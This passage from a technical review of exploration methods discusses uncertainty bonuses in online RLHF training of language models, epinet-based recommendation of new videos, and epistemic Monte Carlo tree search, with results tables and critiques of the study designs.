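An obvious fix is to compare each new response with one from the calibration model, which is how Li and Yan classify XPO and SELM. This fails when the calibration model is poor. Suppose it almost always writes a response with a reward of 0, while two rare responses have rewards of 10 and 8. The poor response beats the first 0.005% of the time and the second 0.03% of the time, so comparisons with it reveal little about which of the two is better. Comparing them directly would favour the better one 88% of the time. The proven loss in this case is small, at least 0.01 per round with a probability of at least 1/64, but it can last for thousands of rounds.

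Li and Yan's solution is to let the comparison partner improve along with the learner. In each round, one response comes from the current model and the other from the previous model, and the zero point also moves to the latest model. They proved that regret then grows at most as

T^((β+1)/(β+2))

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of options and the largest reward. For β close to zero this is about √T, and for β = 1 it is T^(2/3). Earlier guarantees grew as √T for any β, but with a multiplier that could be exponential in the largest reward divided by β.

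Li and Yan's result is purely theoretical, with no experiments, and covers a bandit without prompts. The bound's polynomial dependence on the number of options is also a serious limitation for language. When β is zero, the bound after T rounds contains the square of the number of options times √T. With 1,000 options, it isn't useful until about a trillion rounds, and a language model can write far more than 1,000 responses.

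### How much do the bonuses help?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found another flaw in optimistic bonuses. If nothing fixes the zero point of the reward scores, adding the same amount to every score for a prompt raises the estimated reward without changing any predicted preference, so the bonus has no effect on the language model. A calibration model prevents this, and they acknowledge that the practical versions of VPO, XPO and SELM can work. With other common penalties for moving away from the initial model, they proved that the standard bonus favours responses the initial model already writes often.

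They designed a family of bonuses that are larger for rarer responses. Like a count-based bonus, these measure how rare a response is, not how much the comparisons so far have revealed about it. They tested three versions on two language models over three rounds, with a reward model as the rater. The table gives the percentage of responses that beat the starting model's, using the standard penalty:

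| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| New bonuses (range of three versions) | 79.7–81.0 | 74.3–75.0 |

The three earlier methods beat plain DPO in three of six cases, so their bonuses made no consistent difference in this test. The new bonuses gained one to three points but hardly changed how varied the responses were. The share of distinct word pairs was 27.0% with DPO and between 26.9% and 27.4% with the new bonuses.

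The gains were larger when good responses were rare, as in the wheel bandit. Li, Oh and Li removed the mathematics problems that the starting model solved within two attempts, trained on the remaining 12,000, and gave each model 16 attempts at every test problem. The new bonuses raised the share of problems solved at least once from 57.8% to 64.6–65.8% on an olympiad benchmark, and from 23.2% to 28.2–29.5% on a 2025 competition.

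These bonuses do not measure uncertainty explicitly. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a LinUCB width to DPO. It represents each response by 512 numbers from a frozen language model, and each pair by the difference between its two responses' numbers. The width therefore measures uncertainty about the difference in reward between the two responses, which is the uncertainty a comparison can reduce.

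The paper compares its method, DEPO, with DPO, XPO and an earlier bonus called POPO. The table gives the scores after three rounds, with error margins where reported. The coding rows use a different starting model, and tests of the code instead of the rater.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.6 | 63.1 ± 0.4 | 63.1 ± 0.6 | 63.2 ± 0.4 | 63.2 ± 0.4 |
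| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.4 | 31.2 ± 0.7 | 31.0 ± 0.6 | 31.9 ± 0.6 | 32.5 ± 0.5 |
| Win rate on held-out prompts | | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 74.1 ± 0.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 10.2 | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |
| Coding, easy problems | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| Coding, medium problems | 3.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 18.8 |
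| Coding, hard problems | 6.9 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.7 |

Uncertainty-guided exploration made almost no difference on general knowledge and science. It improved instruction following by about five points over DPO, and easy and medium coding problems by four to five.

It is doubtful whether the width itself produced these gains. DEPO samples both responses in a comparison from the current model, so it does not use the width to choose them. The width appears only in the training objective, inside a sigmoid, and does not depend on the language model's weights, so it can only change how strongly the bonus pushes on each response. With the published settings, a typical width is 0.02, which changes that push by at most about 2%. The overall strength of the bonus mattered more. Doubling it from the best setting lowered the win rate on held-out prompts from 74.1% to 72.4%, about the same as DPO's.

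All of these gains look small next to the tenfold saving in labels that Asghari and colleagues report, but the baselines and measures differ. DPO in these tests already collected new comparisons in each of the three rounds, so the tables measure only what a bonus adds to online training. Asghari and colleagues compared their method with offline training, and they also updated their models after every 64 prompts. A few points of win rate can also correspond to a large saving in labels when win rate rises slowly with more labels. Asghari and colleagues also tried training the language model without a reward model, as DPO does, but could not make it competitive.

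### Recommending new content

A recommendation system has to explore new items because it has no record of how people respond to them. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on Facebook Reels, a short-video service, and describes it as the first online use of an epinet in a recommendation system. The epinet used Thompson sampling to propose videos that fewer than 10,000 users had seen, and a separate ranking system decided which ones to show.

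The test ran for five days, with about 12 million users in each group. The control group got the videos with the highest predicted engagement, with no allowance for uncertainty. Showings of new videos were 17% higher in the epinet group. Likes and completed views per showing also rose, and likes rose most for the videos with the fewest showings. The epinet trained only on a "watch score", which records whether a user watched enough of a video, but the gain in that score was smaller and less significant.

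Two features of the design make the result hard to interpret. The control system lacked both the epinet and the extra prediction network that the epinet group had, so some of the improvement may have come from better predictions instead of exploration. Both groups' models also trained on a shared pool of data from all of the service's recommendation sources. If the control model learned from data from the epinet's exploration, the test understates the value of exploring. Jeon and colleagues think this effect was small because the two groups' users had sufficiently different profiles in the model.

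Offline tests can separate some of these effects. Zhu and Van Roy ran the news test described earlier and another on KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 users gave feedback on nearly all of 3,327 videos, so that almost any recommendation can be scored. They counted how many recommendations each method needed to reach a fixed standard, using the best prediction network for each method:

| Method | News: 20% click rate | Videos: average rating of 2.3 |
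|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | Not reached | 4,500 |
| Linear last layer, UCB | 268,000 | 4,000 |
| Ensemble with fixed random functions | 142,000 | 2,400 |
| Epinet | 145,000 | 2,100 |
| Epinet with richer features | 62,000 | 1,700 |

The methods that estimate uncertainty all needed less data than ε-greedy. In the news test, a little random exploration added almost nothing. ε-greedy reached 18.2%, against 18.1% for the same network always choosing the article with the highest predicted click rate. The standard epinet needed as many recommendations as the ensemble. The 56% saving Zhu and Van Roy report for news came from their version with richer features, which also improve the predictions.

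On the video data, the choice of prediction network affected ratings more than the exploration method did. ε-greedy averaged a rating of 1.41 with a plain network and 2.42 with a network designed for recommendations. Replacing ε-greedy with an epinet on the second network raised the average only to 2.58.

### Exploring through search

In the bandit problems discussed so far, each choice affects only the next reward. In reinforcement learning more generally, a reward may depend on a long sequence of actions, and a learner has to plan how to reach situations it knows little about.

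AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games such as chess and Go, plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree of possible moves, estimates the value of the positions it reaches with a neural network, and gives a bonus to moves that it has simulated only a few times. This search rule resembles UCB, but it counts simulated visits. More computing time increases the counts without adding real experience, so the bonus for a move shrinks even if the network has never trained on positions like the one the move leads to.

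Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, add a second bonus for uncertainty in the networks' estimates. For one simulated path, they calculate

variance = sum of γ^(2j) × variance of the reward at step j + γ^(2k) × variance of the final value

where k is the length of the path and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the learner knows the rewards along the way, and an unfamiliar position with a standard deviation of 1 lies three steps ahead. The standard deviation at the starting point is then 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the learner has a reason to head there now.

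Oren and colleagues combine many simulated paths by averaging their standard deviations. They do not divide the variance by the number of paths, as one would for independent estimates, because every path relies on the same network and may repeat its mistakes. The uncertainty therefore doesn't disappear just because the search runs longer.

One test of uncertainty-guided exploration was writing programs in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. A program was a sequence of up to ten numbers, each with 16 possible values, which gives about a trillion possible programs. The learner got a reward only for a correct program. The harder task was to output the input unchanged. Its known solution is six numbers long, and there are about 17 million sequences of that length. Over 15 runs, AlphaZero with a bonus for uncertainty found a correct program after far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero.

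The learner succeeded much earlier when it measured novelty by counting only the program's input and output, rather than complete states that included the program written so far. Counting only input and output treated programs with the same effect as identical, so the learner tried fewer changes that had no effect on the output.

Oren and colleagues also used the grid task described earlier, in which the only large reward comes after moving right at every step. Ordinary AlphaZero failed on almost every grid, while versions with an uncertainty bonus solved much larger ones. To test whether carrying uncertainty through the search tree helped, the researchers ran a learner that used a similar bonus without doing this, and it needed more attempts. The uncertainty search also helped MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that has to learn the rules as well. Without it, MuZero did not solve the 50-row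 grid in any of five runs.
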